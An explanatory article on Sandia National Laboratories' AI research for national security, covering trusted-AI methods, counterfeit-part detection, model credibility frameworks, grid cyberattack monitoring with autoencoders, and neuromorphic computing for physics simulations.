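# Sandia National Laboratories' artificial intelligence research for national security

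## Sandia's work and the problems it poses for machine learning, up to 2021

Sandia National Laboratories, one of 17 national laboratories owned by the US Department of Energy (DOE), engineers the nonnuclear parts of the country's nuclear weapons. It also works on other national security problems, including power grids, cyberattack and the spread of nuclear weapons. Since 2020 Sandia has run a research program on when artificial intelligence should be trusted in high-consequence decisions, where an error could kill people, make a weapon less reliable or damage critical infrastructure.

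Sandia answers to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons. A contractor, National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia, manages the laboratories. It is a wholly owned subsidiary of Honeywell, and NNSA extended its contract through April 2027 (NNSA, 2022). Sandia has its headquarters in Albuquerque, New Mexico, a second laboratory in Livermore, California, and test sites in Nevada and Hawaii. In fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 through September 2025), it had a workforce of 16,320 and a budget of $5.8 billion, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *By the Numbers* (2026). Weapons work took more than $3.4 billion of that budget, and about $1.6 billion came from sponsors outside DOE.

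### Stockpile stewardship and simulation

Sandia designs parts of nuclear weapons other than the nuclear explosive. In *Artificial Intelligence for Scientific and High Performance Computing at Sandia*, the Sandia manager John Feddema (2020) listed these parts as gas transfer systems, radars, safety systems, neutron generators, and the arming, fuzing and firing systems that control when a weapon detonates. Sandia also produces some parts itself, including neutron generators and microelectronics. According to NNSA's *Sandia National Laboratories*, the laboratory's job includes quality assurance and systems engineering for every US nuclear weapon.

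The United States last conducted a nuclear explosive test in 1992. Stockpile stewardship is the work of keeping nuclear weapons safe and reliable without such tests as their explosives and electronics degrade. Engineers can still shake, heat and irradiate a radar or a firing system on the ground, but they cannot set off a whole weapon to check that everything works together. Computer simulation must fill much of that gap by calculating from physical equations what a test would have shown. Advanced Simulation and Computing (ASC), an NNSA program that dates from 1995, funds this work.

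Sandia took an interest in machine learning partly because detailed simulations are slow. In machine learning, a computer fits a rule to examples instead of following one written by a programmer. A surrogate model is a fast learned model that replaces a slow physics simulation. Using turbulent flow as an example, Feddema reported surrogates that ran 100 to 1,000 times faster than the full simulation and were only 1 percent less accurate. Another Sandia model detects defects in X-ray scans of electronic components in seconds, a task that would take a person hours.

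Weapons engineers already had a routine for deciding how much to trust a simulation. Verification checks that the computer solves its equations correctly. An engineer might run a heat-flow code on a plain metal bar, a problem with a known exact solution, and compare the answers. Validation checks the model against reality, for example by heating a real bar and measuring its temperature. Uncertainty quantification estimates how far a prediction may be wrong, and why. For the bar, it might give a peak temperature of 400 degrees, plus or minus 15, and attribute most of that uncertainty to impurities in the metal.

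The routine does not fully suit machine-learning models. In *Evaluating a Credibility Technical Basis Towards Trusted AI for High Consequence Applications*, the Sandia researcher Erin Acquesta (2024) pointed out that verification is the difficult part, because it checks whether code solves its equations correctly and a machine-learning model does not start from equations. The model's credibility rests on its data, which at Sandia are often the weakest part.

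### The Trusted AI initiative

The initiative grew out of a strategy exercise. In March 2020 the laboratory fellow Gil Herrera (2020) told an external advisory board about a September 2019 white paper on AI. Its recommendations were that Sandia improve its AI research, coordinate that research across the laboratory, and protect foundational work that many missions could use. Ideas from the paper went into the next call for proposals under Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD), which funds exploratory projects that Sandia chooses itself.

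In 2020, Feddema presented the five-year Trusted AI initiative as five research topics: mathematical foundations, uncertainty quantification, models that build in physics or human expertise, learning from limited or poor-quality data, and defense against adversaries. By November 2021, the plan had three thrusts and a roadmap for fiscal years 2020 to 2025. *Sandia's Trusted Artificial Intelligence Strategic Initiative* (Feddema, 2021) illustrates each thrust with a project.

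- Mathematical foundations: Mohammad Khalil's project dealt with transfer learning, which reuses what a model learned on one task for another task with sparse, noisy data. It aimed to work out when to transfer anything at all, from which model, and how much.
- Efficient and secure systems: Gary Saavedra's project tried to detect an adversary's tampering in a running stream of data, where most earlier work had altered the model to make it harder to fool.
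- Usability and trust: David Stracuzzi's project separated the prediction from the decision. A model may put the chance of a fault at 10 percent, but whether to act, or to pay for another measurement first, depends on what each kind of mistake would cost.

The usability thrust had no counterpart in the 2020 list, which was entirely about models and data. In *Research Needs for Trusted Analytics in National Security Settings*, Stracuzzi and Speed (2020) argued for studying the people who use models as well. Their goals were appropriate use and better decisions, rather than trust itself. They noted that people can trust a model too much, stop noticing its errors, and perform worse than before. They rejected the common view that analysts ignore good models for lack of trust, and that better accuracy or clearer explanations would fix this. In their example, a doctor with a COVID-19 test result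 makes a diagnosis that differs from the statistically best one. The doctor may have given the test too much weight, or may have trusted it properly and misjudged the symptoms, and an observer who sees only the diagnosis usually cannot tell which.

Funding was shifting toward AI in any case. In fiscal 2020, 80 LDRD projects had a significant AI focus, roughly 20 percent of the total, and in fiscal 2021 the number was 126, or 28 percent. Those percentages imply that the whole LDRD portfolio also grew, from about 400 projects to about 450, but AI's share still rose. Some of the increase may have come from a broader count, since Feddema's 2021 figure also included projects that made significant use of AI without being about it. Outside LDRD, he counted nine AI projects under DOE's Office of Science and seven under ASC in fiscal 2021. ASC's needs were more immediate than the initiative's, and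 Oldfield (2022), in *AI for Security*, listed among them physics simulations that need less computing and physics models drawn from data.

The five-year goal was to move toward a process for certifying AI, much as engineers qualify a component before it goes into a weapon. Progress was slow. By July 2025 the initiative had produced methods for testing and defending models, but INCOSE's *A Systems Perspective on Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the announcement of a talk by Stracuzzi that month, still referred to "the effort to develop a certification process".

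### How Sandia's problems differ from industry's

Feddema's two talks give much the same reasons for not just using the machine learning that industry has built, and the first concerns data. Sandia may have large volumes of simulated data for a problem but only a handful of physical measurements. Often it has little or no ground truth (confirmed right answers) and few examples of what it is looking for.

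A model then has to extrapolate to cases unlike any in its training data. Someone looking for a hidden nuclear program cannot assume that it will resemble the known ones. Recognizing military targets is harder still, because the other side disguises its equipment and, as Feddema noted, holds back its most distinctive capabilities and tactics "exclusively for war". Training data collected in peacetime would therefore not include them. An adversary may also corrupt the data to hide something or sabotage the model.

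Time and hardware limits further narrow the choice of model. Some missions allow hours or days for a decision, while others allow between milliseconds and minutes. Analysts who defend computer networks face many transactions a minute. A model that has to run inside a small device, with tight limits on size, weight and power, cannot use a data center, which is one reason Sandia is interested in low-power hardware.

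Other organizations face some of the same problems. Banks have fraudsters who adapt, and hospitals have diseases with very few cases. Sandia has a stronger claim to be different when these problems occur together, since a single task may involve scarce data, an active opponent and errors with very serious consequences. The claim is weaker wherever a good simulator exists, because a simulator can generate training examples on demand. *Sandia Information Sciences Initiative* (Kleban, 2021) described a project in which a program learned by trial and error to keep a simulated power grid stable. On a simple grid, the trained program stayed within safe limits nearly always, compared with about 8 percent of the time for random moves.

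### Counterfeit and aging parts

No such simulator exists for weapon electronics. Feddema listed the detection of counterfeit and aging parts among the nuclear deterrence problems for AI, and said it involved very little data, many sources of variation, no mathematical foundation or physical models, and no known limit on what could be learned from the data. Commercial off-the-shelf components are used throughout the stockpile, and engineers want to check each one before it is installed and monitor its condition afterwards. They can get information about a part by cutting it open, but doing so destroys the part.

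Sandia's alternative is power spectrum analysis. An engineer sends a rapidly pulsing voltage into a chip's power pin, typically with the other signal pins left unconnected, a condition that never occurs in normal use. The chip slightly distorts the pulses. A spectrum analyzer measures the signal's strength at about 800 frequencies, and the engineer divides this spectrum by that of a reference. The measurement takes less than 15 seconds and leaves the part intact. Statistical software then condenses the data. In *Power Spectrum Analysis (PSA) for Counterfeit and Aging Detection*, Tangyunyong and Loubriel (2018) reduced 80,000 readings from 100 parts to 300 numbers, three per part.

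The method is sensitive. In the 2017 paper *Power Spectrum Analysis (PSA)*, Tangyunyong, Cole and colleagues found that microcontrollers labeled as 16-kilobyte grouped with some of the 32-kilobyte ones. They opened the packages and found the same 32-kilobyte chip in both, differing only in its identification code. They also baked Zener diodes, small components that hold a voltage steady, at 140 °C for two 500-hour periods. Conventional electrical tests showed no significant change, but the spectra shifted clearly after the first period. Microscopy showed that a layer of copper-aluminum compound had grown at a wire connection in an aged diode. The team suggested that this layer may explain the shift, but that explanation falls short of a physical model that predicts an aged diode's spectrum.

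Sensitivity was part of the problem. In *Evaluation of COTS Electronics by Power Spectrum Analysis and Multivariate Data Analysis*, DeJong, Multari and colleagues (2022) tried to estimate a diode's age from its spectrum. They aged about 100 diodes in hot, humid air and measured them at the start and after each of four rounds of aging. Their model estimated age as a weighted sum of the 801 readings in a spectrum. Following the usual practice in machine learning, they fitted the weights on 303 spectra and tested the model on 130 others they had set aside. It predicted the ages for those 130 well.

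But the team had also measured ten unaged control diodes in every session, and the model assigned them rising ages along with the test parts. Its estimates tracked the measurement date. The instrument's behavior changed slightly between sessions, and because the team measured all the test parts of a given age in the same session, date and age rose together.

The held-out test could not have caught this, because the 130 spectra came from the same sessions as the 303 and had the same quirks. Choosing the held-out spectra at random would have made no difference. More spectra from those sessions would not have helped either, because the experiment had only about five data points, one per session, for separating age from date. A physical model might have exposed the problem by ruling out some of the frequencies that the weights relied on, but the team had no such model and only the controls to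 detect it.

The team corrected the data by subtracting the controls' average spectrum for each date. The model's age estimates for the controls then held steady, and it could still estimate the age of the other diodes, though with a wide spread. The correction assumes that the instrument's drift adds to each reading, and it would fail if the drift multiplied the readings. A similar problem appeared in conventional voltage tests of the same group, where the model estimated that unaged parts measured after October 2021 had aged. The team attributed this to a change in the test set-up or the units.

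Even with a perfect instrument, sample size would make it difficult to show that a model is reliable enough. Feddema wrote that Sandia typically designs to "Five 9's" of reliability, or one failure in 100,000. If a model makes no mistakes on 100 held-out parts, its true error rate could still be as high as 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence. Showing an error rate below one in 100,000 by testing alone would take about 300,000 parts without a mistake.

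Counterfeits and unforeseen defects add another obstacle, since nobody can collect examples of every way in which a part might be bad. DeJong and colleagues therefore also built models from good parts alone and flagged whatever looked different. For each part they computed Q, the portion of its spectrum that the model of good parts could not reproduce, and T², its distance from the average good part within the model. They divided each by its limit for good parts and combined them in one score:

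G = √(Q/Q_limit + T²/T²_limit)

A part with a score above √2 was suspect. On one lot of Sandia-made chips, the score flagged all 240 measurements of irradiated chips, with 2 to 8 false alarms among 80 good ones, depending on the test voltage. It flagged at most 8 of 60 measurements of chips that had only been through accelerated aging. Even a modest model needed many past measurements. The team had ten unchanged chips, each measured in 32 sessions over four years, and had to build the model on at least six of them before it reliably classified the remaining four as normal.

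For another lot, the researchers used Q alone instead of the combined score. With a stricter limit, they missed only 1 of 292 aged measurements and raised no false alarms among 117 good ones. Part of this near-perfect separation could again be due to the measurement dates. According to their table, the good measurements were taken in October 2016 and the aged ones on a single day in April 2017, one of three dates on which the control chips also read abnormally. Correcting with the controls may have removed some of the difference between dates, but it had not removed all of it in the irradiated lot.

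## Trustworthy models and defense against cyberattack, 2021 to 2026

Whether an engineer should use a part depends on the harm each possible mistake would do, as well as the chance that the part is bad. Suppose a model estimates a 10 percent chance that a part is counterfeit. Using a counterfeit would cause a loss of 100, in any unit, and rejecting a good part would cause a loss of 5. Using the part then has an expected loss of 0.10 × 100 = 10, while rejecting it has an expected loss of 0.90 × 5 = 4.5. The engineer should reject the part, although it is probably genuine. With these losses, rejection is the better choice whenever the chance of a counterfeit is above about 4.8 percent.

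David Stracuzzi's project in the Trusted AI initiative dealt with such choices when the probability itself is in doubt. If the model put the chance of a counterfeit at 10 percent but the true chance were 3 percent, using the part would cost 3 on average and rejecting it 4.85. An engineer who believed the model would then throw away good parts.

### Deciding when to rely on a model

Field and Darling (2022), in *A Decision Theoretic Approach To Optimizing Machine Learning Decisions with Prediction Uncertainty*, worked out the project's method using malicious web links as an example. They assigned a penalty of 20 to letting a user open a malicious link, 5 to blocking a harmless one and 1 to blocking a malicious one. With those invented penalties, a network administrator should allow a link only if it has at least a 19 in 24 chance, or about 79 percent, of being harmless.

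To see how firm a probability is, they train the same kind of model many times on random samples of the training data and compare the answers. An average of 50 percent might mean that every model was undecided, or that half were sure the link was harmless and half were sure it was malicious. Field and Darling measure the difference with the minimum prediction deviation (MPD). For each class, they take the probability p that each model gives it and calculate

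√(mean of (1 − p)²)

The MPD is the smallest of these values. With two classes, it is 0 if every model gives the same class a probability of 1, 0.5 if every model gives each class a probability of 0.5, and 0.71 if half the models give one class a probability of 1 and the other half give the other class a probability of 1.

Another measure, the local outlier factor, compares how densely the training examples surround a new case with how densely they surround its neighbors. A high value suggests that the model is extrapolating. If either measure exceeds a limit set by the user, the user does not act on the model's output. On an artificial data set, the outlier check missed 3 of the 20 outliers and wrongly flagged 5 of the 200 ordinary points.

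For cases that pass both checks, Field and Darling calculate expected costs from the share of models that rank each class first, rather than from the average probability. This can discard the information that mattered in the counterfeit example. If every model gave a part a 10 percent chance of being counterfeit, every model would rank "genuine" first, so the calculation would treat the chance of a counterfeit as zero and the engineer would install the part. A lower threshold for calling a part counterfeit would prevent this, but someone would have to choose it with the costs in mind.

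The method still did well on web links. *Decision Science for Machine Learning (DeSciML)* (Field, Darling and colleagues, 2022) compared four approaches on the same test set.

| Approach | Accuracy | Malicious links opened | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 90.6% | 1,221 | $3.10 |
| Classifier trained with error costs | 79.4% | 185 | $0.65 |
| Expected cost, single probability | 84.4% | 309 | $0.40 |
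| Expected cost, with uncertainty | 98.5% | 249 | $0.23 |

The ordinary classifier had the second-best accuracy but by far the highest loss. The classifier trained with error costs let the fewest malicious links through, but it blocked so many harmless ones that it lost more than either expected-cost method. The dollar figures depend on the costs the team chose, and a utility or a weapons program would have to supply its own.

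In the project's final report, *Decision Science for Machine Learning (DeSciML)*, Darling, Field and colleagues named surveillance of stockpile parts as a future use. By May 2023, according to Sandia's *Optimizing machine learning decisions with prediction uncertainty*, developers were building the methods into national security applications, which the laboratory did not name.

### Six questions about a scientific model

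The accuracy of expected costs depends on the model used to calculate them. For physics simulations, Sandia already had a way to organize the evidence for a model's reliability, the Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM), which William Oberkampf, Martin Pilch and Timothy Trucano introduced in 2007. It has six elements, each with levels from 0 to 3. The level a simulation needs depends on how serious the decision is and how heavily it relies on the simulation. For uncertainty quantification, judgment alone is enough for level 0, which suits an early study with little at stake. Level 3, for decisions such as certification, requires a comprehensive analysis and independent peer review.

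In 2021 an ASC-funded team under Ahmad Rushdi and Erin Acquesta began to adapt PCMM to scientific machine learning, which applies machine learning to physical systems, often together with known equations. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Credibility in Scientific Machine Learning* (2021), the team started with electrical signals from nondestructive tests of stockpile components. It wanted to distinguish unavoidable noise from uncertainty that more data or a better model could reduce. *The ASC Advanced Machine Learning Initiative at Sandia National Laboratories* (Oldfield and Feddema, 2021) reports that the team had moved on to a more general framework by October. Sandia News' *Ensure machine learning results are accurate* lists the six questions in the adapted PCMM.

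- Data representation: Do the data cover the cases that the model will meet? This replaces PCMM's question about whether a simulated object has the right shape. Evidence includes a datasheet that records where the data came from and their known limits. The aging diodes that Sandia measured in only five sessions would have raised a warning here.
- Physical knowledge: Which phenomena must the model preserve, and does it? Experts can list the phenomena and rank them by importance. Developers can also build known equations into the model. In an epidemic model that Acquesta used as an example, standard equations describe how infection spreads and a neural network learns a correction for what they leave out.
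- Code correctness: Does the software do what its developers intended? Darling, Milewicz and colleagues proposed tests at several levels, as in ordinary software engineering, from single pieces of code to the whole system.
- Explainability: Can the people who use the model find out why it gives its answers? Evidence includes the inputs that most influenced a prediction, along with some check that this account is accurate.
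- Validation: Do the predictions match real measurements that the developers kept out of training?
- Uncertainty: What could make a prediction wrong, and which of those causes could the team reduce?

*Scientific ML for National Security* (Oldfield, 2023) identified validation and uncertainty quantification as the core areas of existing research on the credibility of machine learning. For code correctness, Acquesta described a gap between theory and practice. A theorem guarantees that a large enough neural network can approximate a very wide range of functions, but not that training will find the right one. Training can stop at a poor solution even when the code has no bugs.

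Validation is also difficult when data are scarce. In *Testing and Evaluation of Data Analytic Approaches for Nonproliferation*, Anderson, Stewart and colleagues (2023) warned that developers who repeatedly reuse the same held-out data gradually fit their model to it, which makes their results look better than they should. They also recommended continued monitoring after deployment, since new data may drift from the training data.

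Acquesta pointed out that even a good uncertainty estimate does not reveal a bug or show whether the team is solving the right problem. A neural network that corrects a set of equations may also add uncertainty through its weights, design and numerical errors.

### Grading an explanation

Explainability had no direct counterpart in PCMM, so the team wrote its own levels for it. In *A Framework for Evaluating the Maturity Level of Machine Learning Explanations*, Goode, Acquesta and colleagues (2024) proposed four criteria. Developers have to justify using an opaque model where a simpler one might do, explain its behavior both overall and for single predictions, submit the work to review, and limit what they assume about the relationships the model has learned. The levels range from 0, where developers can rely on judgment and need no explanations, to 3, where they need comprehensive explanations,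 an assessment of those explanations and reviewers from outside the institution.

In March 2025, Goode, Acquesta and colleagues explained in *Evaluating the Maturity Level of Scientific Machine Learning Explainability* that reviewers would follow PCMM's approach, checking whether a team had met a requirement without prescribing a method. This keeps the maturity levels usable as methods change. It also leaves reviewers to decide whether a particular explanation is good enough, and the field has no agreed standard for that. An explanation is an approximation of the model, so it can be wrong even when it looks sensible.

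Anderson and colleagues described a case from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where researchers classified spectrograms, which are pictures of how a signal's frequencies change over time. Experts expected the important parts to form vertical stripes. Some explanations from a model trained on everyday photographs highlighted these stripes, but the model had labeled those spectrograms "curtains." An expert who saw only the highlighted stripes would have approved of them. The researchers found the mistake because they also looked at the model's predictions.

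### The Trust Calibration Maturity Model

The PCMM adaptation is mainly for developers and technical reviewers. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness of AI* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) presents a model meant to help analysts decide how far to rely on a system. The model has five dimensions, and an expert who knows the system scores each from 1 (not addressed) to 4 (comprehensive). A system must meet every requirement at a level to earn that score.

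The scores apply to a system used for a particular task. One of the team's two examples was ChatGPT with GPT-4, answering nuclear science questions for a nonproliferation analyst. The other was a group of PhaseNet models, which detect the arrival of seismic waves, applied to recordings from Italy.

| Dimension | What the expert considers | ChatGPT | PhaseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance characterization | How well someone has measured performance on the task | 2 | 3 |
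| Bias and robustness | Systematic errors, and stability when conditions change | 2 | 1 |
| Transparency | Whether users can understand how the system reaches a result | 1 | 2 |
| Safety and security | Protection against misuse, tampering and leaks | 2 | 1 |
| Usability | Interface, training and user feedback | 3 | 1 |

ChatGPT had been tested on general science but not on the nuclear questions the analyst would ask. The team knew of only one public set of such questions, with 100 items. ChatGPT could generate explanations of its answers when prompted, but it scored 1 for transparency because outsiders could not inspect its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. PhaseNet scored 3 for performance because researchers had measured its performance on Italian data and estimated the uncertainty. It scored only 1 for bias and robustness because they had identified and measured some bias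 but had not measured robustness.

A rating records what people have checked and does not predict how often a system will be wrong. Steinmetz and colleagues state that a high performance score reflects confidence in the measurement, not necessarily good results. PhaseNet received its 3 with a recall of 0.80 ± 0.05, so it missed about one in five arrivals. A language model much better than GPT-4 would still score only 2 for performance if nobody had tested it on nuclear questions.

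The scores may still help an analyst notice that a good result on a general test is weak evidence of performance on the task at hand. The paper has two worked examples but no experiment with users, so it is unknown whether the scores lead to better decisions. The team acknowledged that some criteria are subjective, so two experts might score the same system differently.

### Language models and tampering

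Sandia staff have had an internal chat tool, SandiaAI Chat, since May 2024, according to Sandia News' *AI and Computing*. False answers are the main difficulty in using language models for high-consequence work. On February 7, 2025, Sandia applied for a patent on methods that use a knowledge graph, a database of facts and the links between them. Software gives the language model trusted facts from the graph before the model answers, then automatically checks the answer against the graph. For example, it could compare a stated link between a part and its manufacturer with the recorded one. The check depends on the graph being correct, and it cannot confirm claims about anything the graph omits.

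Sandia and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory also ran a biosafety red-teaming pilot with the Department of Commerce's AI Safety Institute to probe a language model for risks.

An accurate model may still be open to attack. The Sandia paper *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (2023) sets out a procedure for examining a whole system, including the computers and data around the model. An adversary may disguise an input, corrupt the training data, steal the model or the information in it, or use the model to cause harm. Known defenses have had limited success. Assessors need the training data, test data and the model itself for a satisfactory review, but typically receive only documentation and the finished system.

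Gary Saavedra's project on tampering used streams of data because, Feddema said, they give more insight than isolated examples. It aimed to treat several kinds of attack within one mathematical framework. This was a proposal in 2021, and Feddema gave no detection rates for it.

### griDNA and the power grid

An attack on the power grid can leave traces in network traffic and in the electricity. Utilities often have separate teams monitor the two, and at Sandia's local utility the cybersecurity staff and the system operators work in separate buildings. Sandia developed griDNA, an LDRD-funded monitoring system, to analyze both kinds of data together.

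The electrical data are frequency, voltage and current, which sensors report 60 times a second. Network data arrive irregularly, whenever devices communicate. Project leader Shamina Hossain-McKenzie explained in Tech Briefs' *How AI Can Protect the Electric Grid* that the team groups both into time windows so that one model can process them, and that it had to experiment to find windows that worked.

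The model is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Sandia trains it only on data from normal operation, so it learns to reconstruct normal patterns well. Unfamiliar patterns produce a larger reconstruction error, and software raises an alert when the error is too high. The errors for individual measurements help identify the kind of event. High errors in the network data alone suggest a cyberattack, such as a flood of traffic meant to overwhelm a device. If errors are also high in the electrical data, someone may be feeding false readings into the system.

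*A Comparison Study of Feature Extraction and Data Fusion Techniques* (2023) tested the autoencoder against two other ways of condensing the data and found all three feasible. The autoencoder had the advantage of also detecting anomalies without labeled examples, which is useful because real attacks are rare and the next one may look different. However, a harmless but unusual event can also cause a large error, and an attack that stays close to normal patterns may cause only a small one.

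griDNA can run on a single-board computer about the size of a pack of cards. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Protecting the grid with artificial intelligence*, the team wanted something inexpensive that a utility could add to old equipment. The software can also run on existing security devices, and the team has been testing it on one made by Sierra Nevada Corporation. Processing data on site lets each device raise its own alerts. Devices within one utility can share data as well as alerts, to show whether a problem is spreading. Separate utilities share only results and alerts, which protects details of their systems.

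The team first tested griDNA on a simulated grid and its control network, then connected the small computers to simulated attacks and faults. R&D World reported that both sets of trials succeeded. In *Cyber-Physical Data Fusion & Threat Detection with LSTM-Based Autoencoders in the Grid*, Fragkos, Blakely and colleagues (2024) applied an autoencoder designed for sequences to data from a grid testbed. The autoencoder separated normal from abnormal data with perfect accuracy on that test.

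The team is field-testing griDNA at the Public Service Company of New Mexico's Prosperity solar farm, where they installed both the single-board computers and the version for existing devices. The site provides more realistic network traffic than a testbed. Sandia's published accounts of the trial give no detection or false-alarm rates, so they do not show how well griDNA works there.

The false-alarm rate matters a great deal for a system that runs all day. If griDNA judged one window of data per second, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent would produce about 86 false alarms a day at each device. A laboratory test with a few thousand normal windows could easily produce no false alarms even if the true rate were too high for operators to tolerate.

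### Finding where an attack is

griDNA's autoencoder can detect a problem but cannot pinpoint where it began. A newer Sandia project, Communications and Cybersecurity for the Energy Edge (C2E2), aims to do both. DOE's Office of Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response funded it in 2024. Sandia Lab News' *Fighting AI with AI to keep the lights on* (2026) describes its use of large language models, which do not replace the model that detects threats. They prepare the data for it.

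To locate a threat, the system needs data on how the equipment and networks connect and what the sensors measure. Engineers can describe the connections in text, together with the measurements and network data. A language model turns this material into a clean dataset, which a separate machine-learning model uses to detect and locate any threats.

Georgios Fragkos, who leads the project and also worked on the earlier autoencoder, spent two months preparing data by hand and reached 85 percent accuracy in detecting threats. With language models preparing the data, training takes a couple of hours and accuracy is 95 percent. The 85 percent is well below the perfect result he and his colleagues published in 2024, but the tests used different systems, so the figures are not directly comparable. One reason the newer problem was harder, according to Fragkos, is that sophisticated threats produced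 small anomalies that stayed within normal ranges.

Readers also cannot tell from the 95 percent accuracy figure how many attacks the system misses or how many false alarms it raises. If 5 percent of the test cases were attacks, a system that never raised an alarm would also be 95 percent accurate. The figure does not separate detecting a threat from locating it, which Fragkos called the hardest part.

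Unlike griDNA, the language models may invent or misread data, which could cause the detection model to report a threat that does not exist or miss a real one. Fragkos called the problem "still a big question mark" and planned to make such errors measurable before testing C2E2 with a utility. Another Sandia project, funded by the same DOE office, is developing software that would choose and carry out responses to attacks. A false alarm there could trigger a response that disrupts equipment that was working normally.

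## Brain-inspired computers for physics calculations, 2022 to 2026

griDNA's neural network runs as software on an ordinary processor. Sandia also runs neuromorphic computers, whose circuits imitate neurons that exchange brief pulses called spikes. Its researchers have tried these machines on physics calculations as well as on AI, hoping to cut the energy that weapons simulations need.

### Spiking neurons and memory

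The most common artificial spiking neuron stores one number, which decays toward zero over time. Spikes arrive from other neurons through connections called synapses, and each spike adds its synapse's weight to the number. When the number passes a threshold, the neuron sends a spike to its neighbors and resets. Suppose the threshold is 1, each incoming spike adds 0.4, and the number loses 10 percent per time step. Spikes in three consecutive steps bring it to 0.4, 0.76 and then 1.08, so the neuron fires. If the spikes arrived five steps apart, it would never fire.

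An ordinary computer keeps its program and data in a memory separate from the processor and fetches them as it works. The bigger the memory, the farther the data have to travel, which takes energy. Memory access accounts for most of the energy that computers use today, according to the Sandia neuroscientist Brad Aimone in *Neuromorphic Computing* (2025). A neuromorphic chip stores each neuron's number and weights next to the circuits that use them. The network itself is the program, so the chip has no instructions to fetch. A neuron that does not fire sends nothing, which saves more energy.

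In return, the whole network has to fit on the chips, whereas an ordinary computer can work through a large problem piece by piece. Real chips also fall short of the ideal. On Intel's Loihi, many neurons share one core, which saves space but takes more time because the core updates them mostly one after another.

### Random walks

Sandia's first prominent result with this hardware, published in *Nature Electronics* in 2022, was about random walks. A walker moves at random from point to point on a grid, and averaging the results of many walkers can solve equations from physics. For example, to find the temperature at one spot in a metal bar after a minute, a program can start thousands of walkers there, let each wander for a simulated minute, and average the original temperatures of the places where they end up. Similar methods can track radiation through an electronic component.

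Graphics processing units (GPUs), which do much of the computing in modern supercomputers, are not well suited to simulating random walks. They are fastest when they apply one instruction to many pieces of data at once, but random walkers soon need different instructions from one another.

In the preprint of that article, *Neuromorphic scaling advantages for energy-efficient random walk computations*, Smith, Hill and colleagues (2021) built a circuit of 10 to 20 neurons for each grid point. The circuit counts arriving walkers, represented as spikes, and sends each one to a randomly chosen neighbor. The team ran a test problem, plain diffusion on a small grid with edges that wrap around, on two neuromorphic chips, IBM's TrueNorth and Intel's first Loihi, and on an Intel Xeon server processor.

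A single thread on the Xeon was faster than either chip, but its running time grew in proportion to the number of walkers, while the chips' running time grew relatively little. Sandia Lab News' *Neuromorphic computing widely applicable, Sandia researchers show* (2022) reported that Loihi also performed about ten times more calculations per unit of energy than the conventional processor. The team estimated the energy from each device's top power rating, the share of the chip in use and the running time, so the factor of ten depends on the accuracy of those ratings.

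Getting results off the chip was also difficult, because reading out every walker's path would slow the system and eventually stop it. The team added a small group of neurons that computed summary statistics, and read out only the statistics.

### Hala Point and NERL Braunfels

Intel's first Loihi chip had 128,000 neurons. In early 2024 Sandia received Hala Point, which packs 1,152 Loihi 2 chips into a case about the size of a microwave oven. The system has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Advancing neuromorphic computing at the Neural Exploration and Research Lab*.

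A second machine, NERL Braunfels, arrived in March 2025 from the German startup SpiNNcloud. It also has 1,152 chips, with 48 SpiNNaker2 chips on each of its 24 boards, but it models only about 175 million neurons. Each chip contains more than 150 small Arm cores, the type of processor used in phones. These cores are more like conventional processors than Loihi's are, which probably explains part of the difference in neuron count. They also let the machine run conventional AI software alongside spiking networks.

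ASC paid for NERL Braunfels because conventional machines are running into limits on power and cooling, program director Thuc Hoang said in Sandia National Laboratories' *Neuromorphic computing for nuclear deterrence solutions*. ASC wants to know which weapons calculations such a machine could take over, and Sandia wants to advise chip designers while they can still change their designs. The first calculations were random walks that tracked heat through objects of different shapes and materials. Sandia's *Brain-based computing for ND solutions* (2025) described SpiNNaker2 chips as 18 times more efficient than GPUs but did not name the task, so the number is of little use for planning a physics simulation.

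### The finite element method on spiking neurons

Random walks require engineers to restate their problem in terms of probabilities. Most already have software for the finite element method, which divides an object into many small pieces and solves equations at the points where the pieces meet. In the January 2025 preprint *Solving Sparse Finite Element Problems on Neuromorphic Hardware*, Theilman and Aimone showed how to run this method on spiking neurons, using an algorithm they call NeuroFEM.

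A thin metal rod gives a small example. Keep both ends at zero degrees and divide the rod into three equal pieces, which leaves two points inside it with unknown temperatures x₁ and x₂. Heat enters at the first point at a rate of 1. Once temperatures are steady, the heat entering a point must equal the heat leaving it. In suitable units, the first point loses x₁ to the cold end and x₁ − x₂ to the second point, so 2x₁ − x₂ = 1. No outside heat enters at the second point, so −x₁ + 2x₂ = 0. In matrix form this is

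Ax = b, with A = [[2, −1], [−1, 2]] and b = (1, 0)

A real mesh may have millions of points, but each exchanges heat only with its neighbors, so almost every entry in A is zero.

NeuroFEM finds x by letting it change over time according to

dx/dt = b − Ax

If x starts at (0, 0), the right-hand side is (1, 0), so at first only x₁ rises. As x₁ increases, x₂ starts to rise too. After 1 unit of time x is about (0.47, 0.16), and after 3 units it is about (0.64, 0.31). It settles at (2/3, 1/3), where b − Ax is zero, so both equations hold.

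No single neuron stores x₁ or x₂. Each mesh point has a group of 8 or 16 neurons, and a value called the readout that serves as the solution at that point. Every spike from half of the group pushes the readout up by a fixed amount g, and every spike from the other half pushes it down by g. Between spikes the readout decays at a rate λ. If the matrix Γ lists which neuron pushes which readout, and s stands for the spikes, then

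dx/dt = −λx + Γs

A neuron needs to respond to the error b − Ax at its own point to steer the readout toward the solution. Theilman and Aimone therefore set the weights between neurons to ΓᵀAΓ. Spikes that arrive through these weights decay at the same rate λ and add up to the neuron's share of Ax. The neuron subtracts that sum from a constant input, its share of b, to get the local error.

In the rod example, suppose each point has just one "up" neuron and one "down" neuron. A spike from the up neuron at the first point has a weight of 2g² on that neuron and −g² on the up neuron at the second point. Because neurons subtract this input, the spike makes another upward push less likely at the first point and more likely at the second. Similarly, warming the first point of the rod also warms the second.

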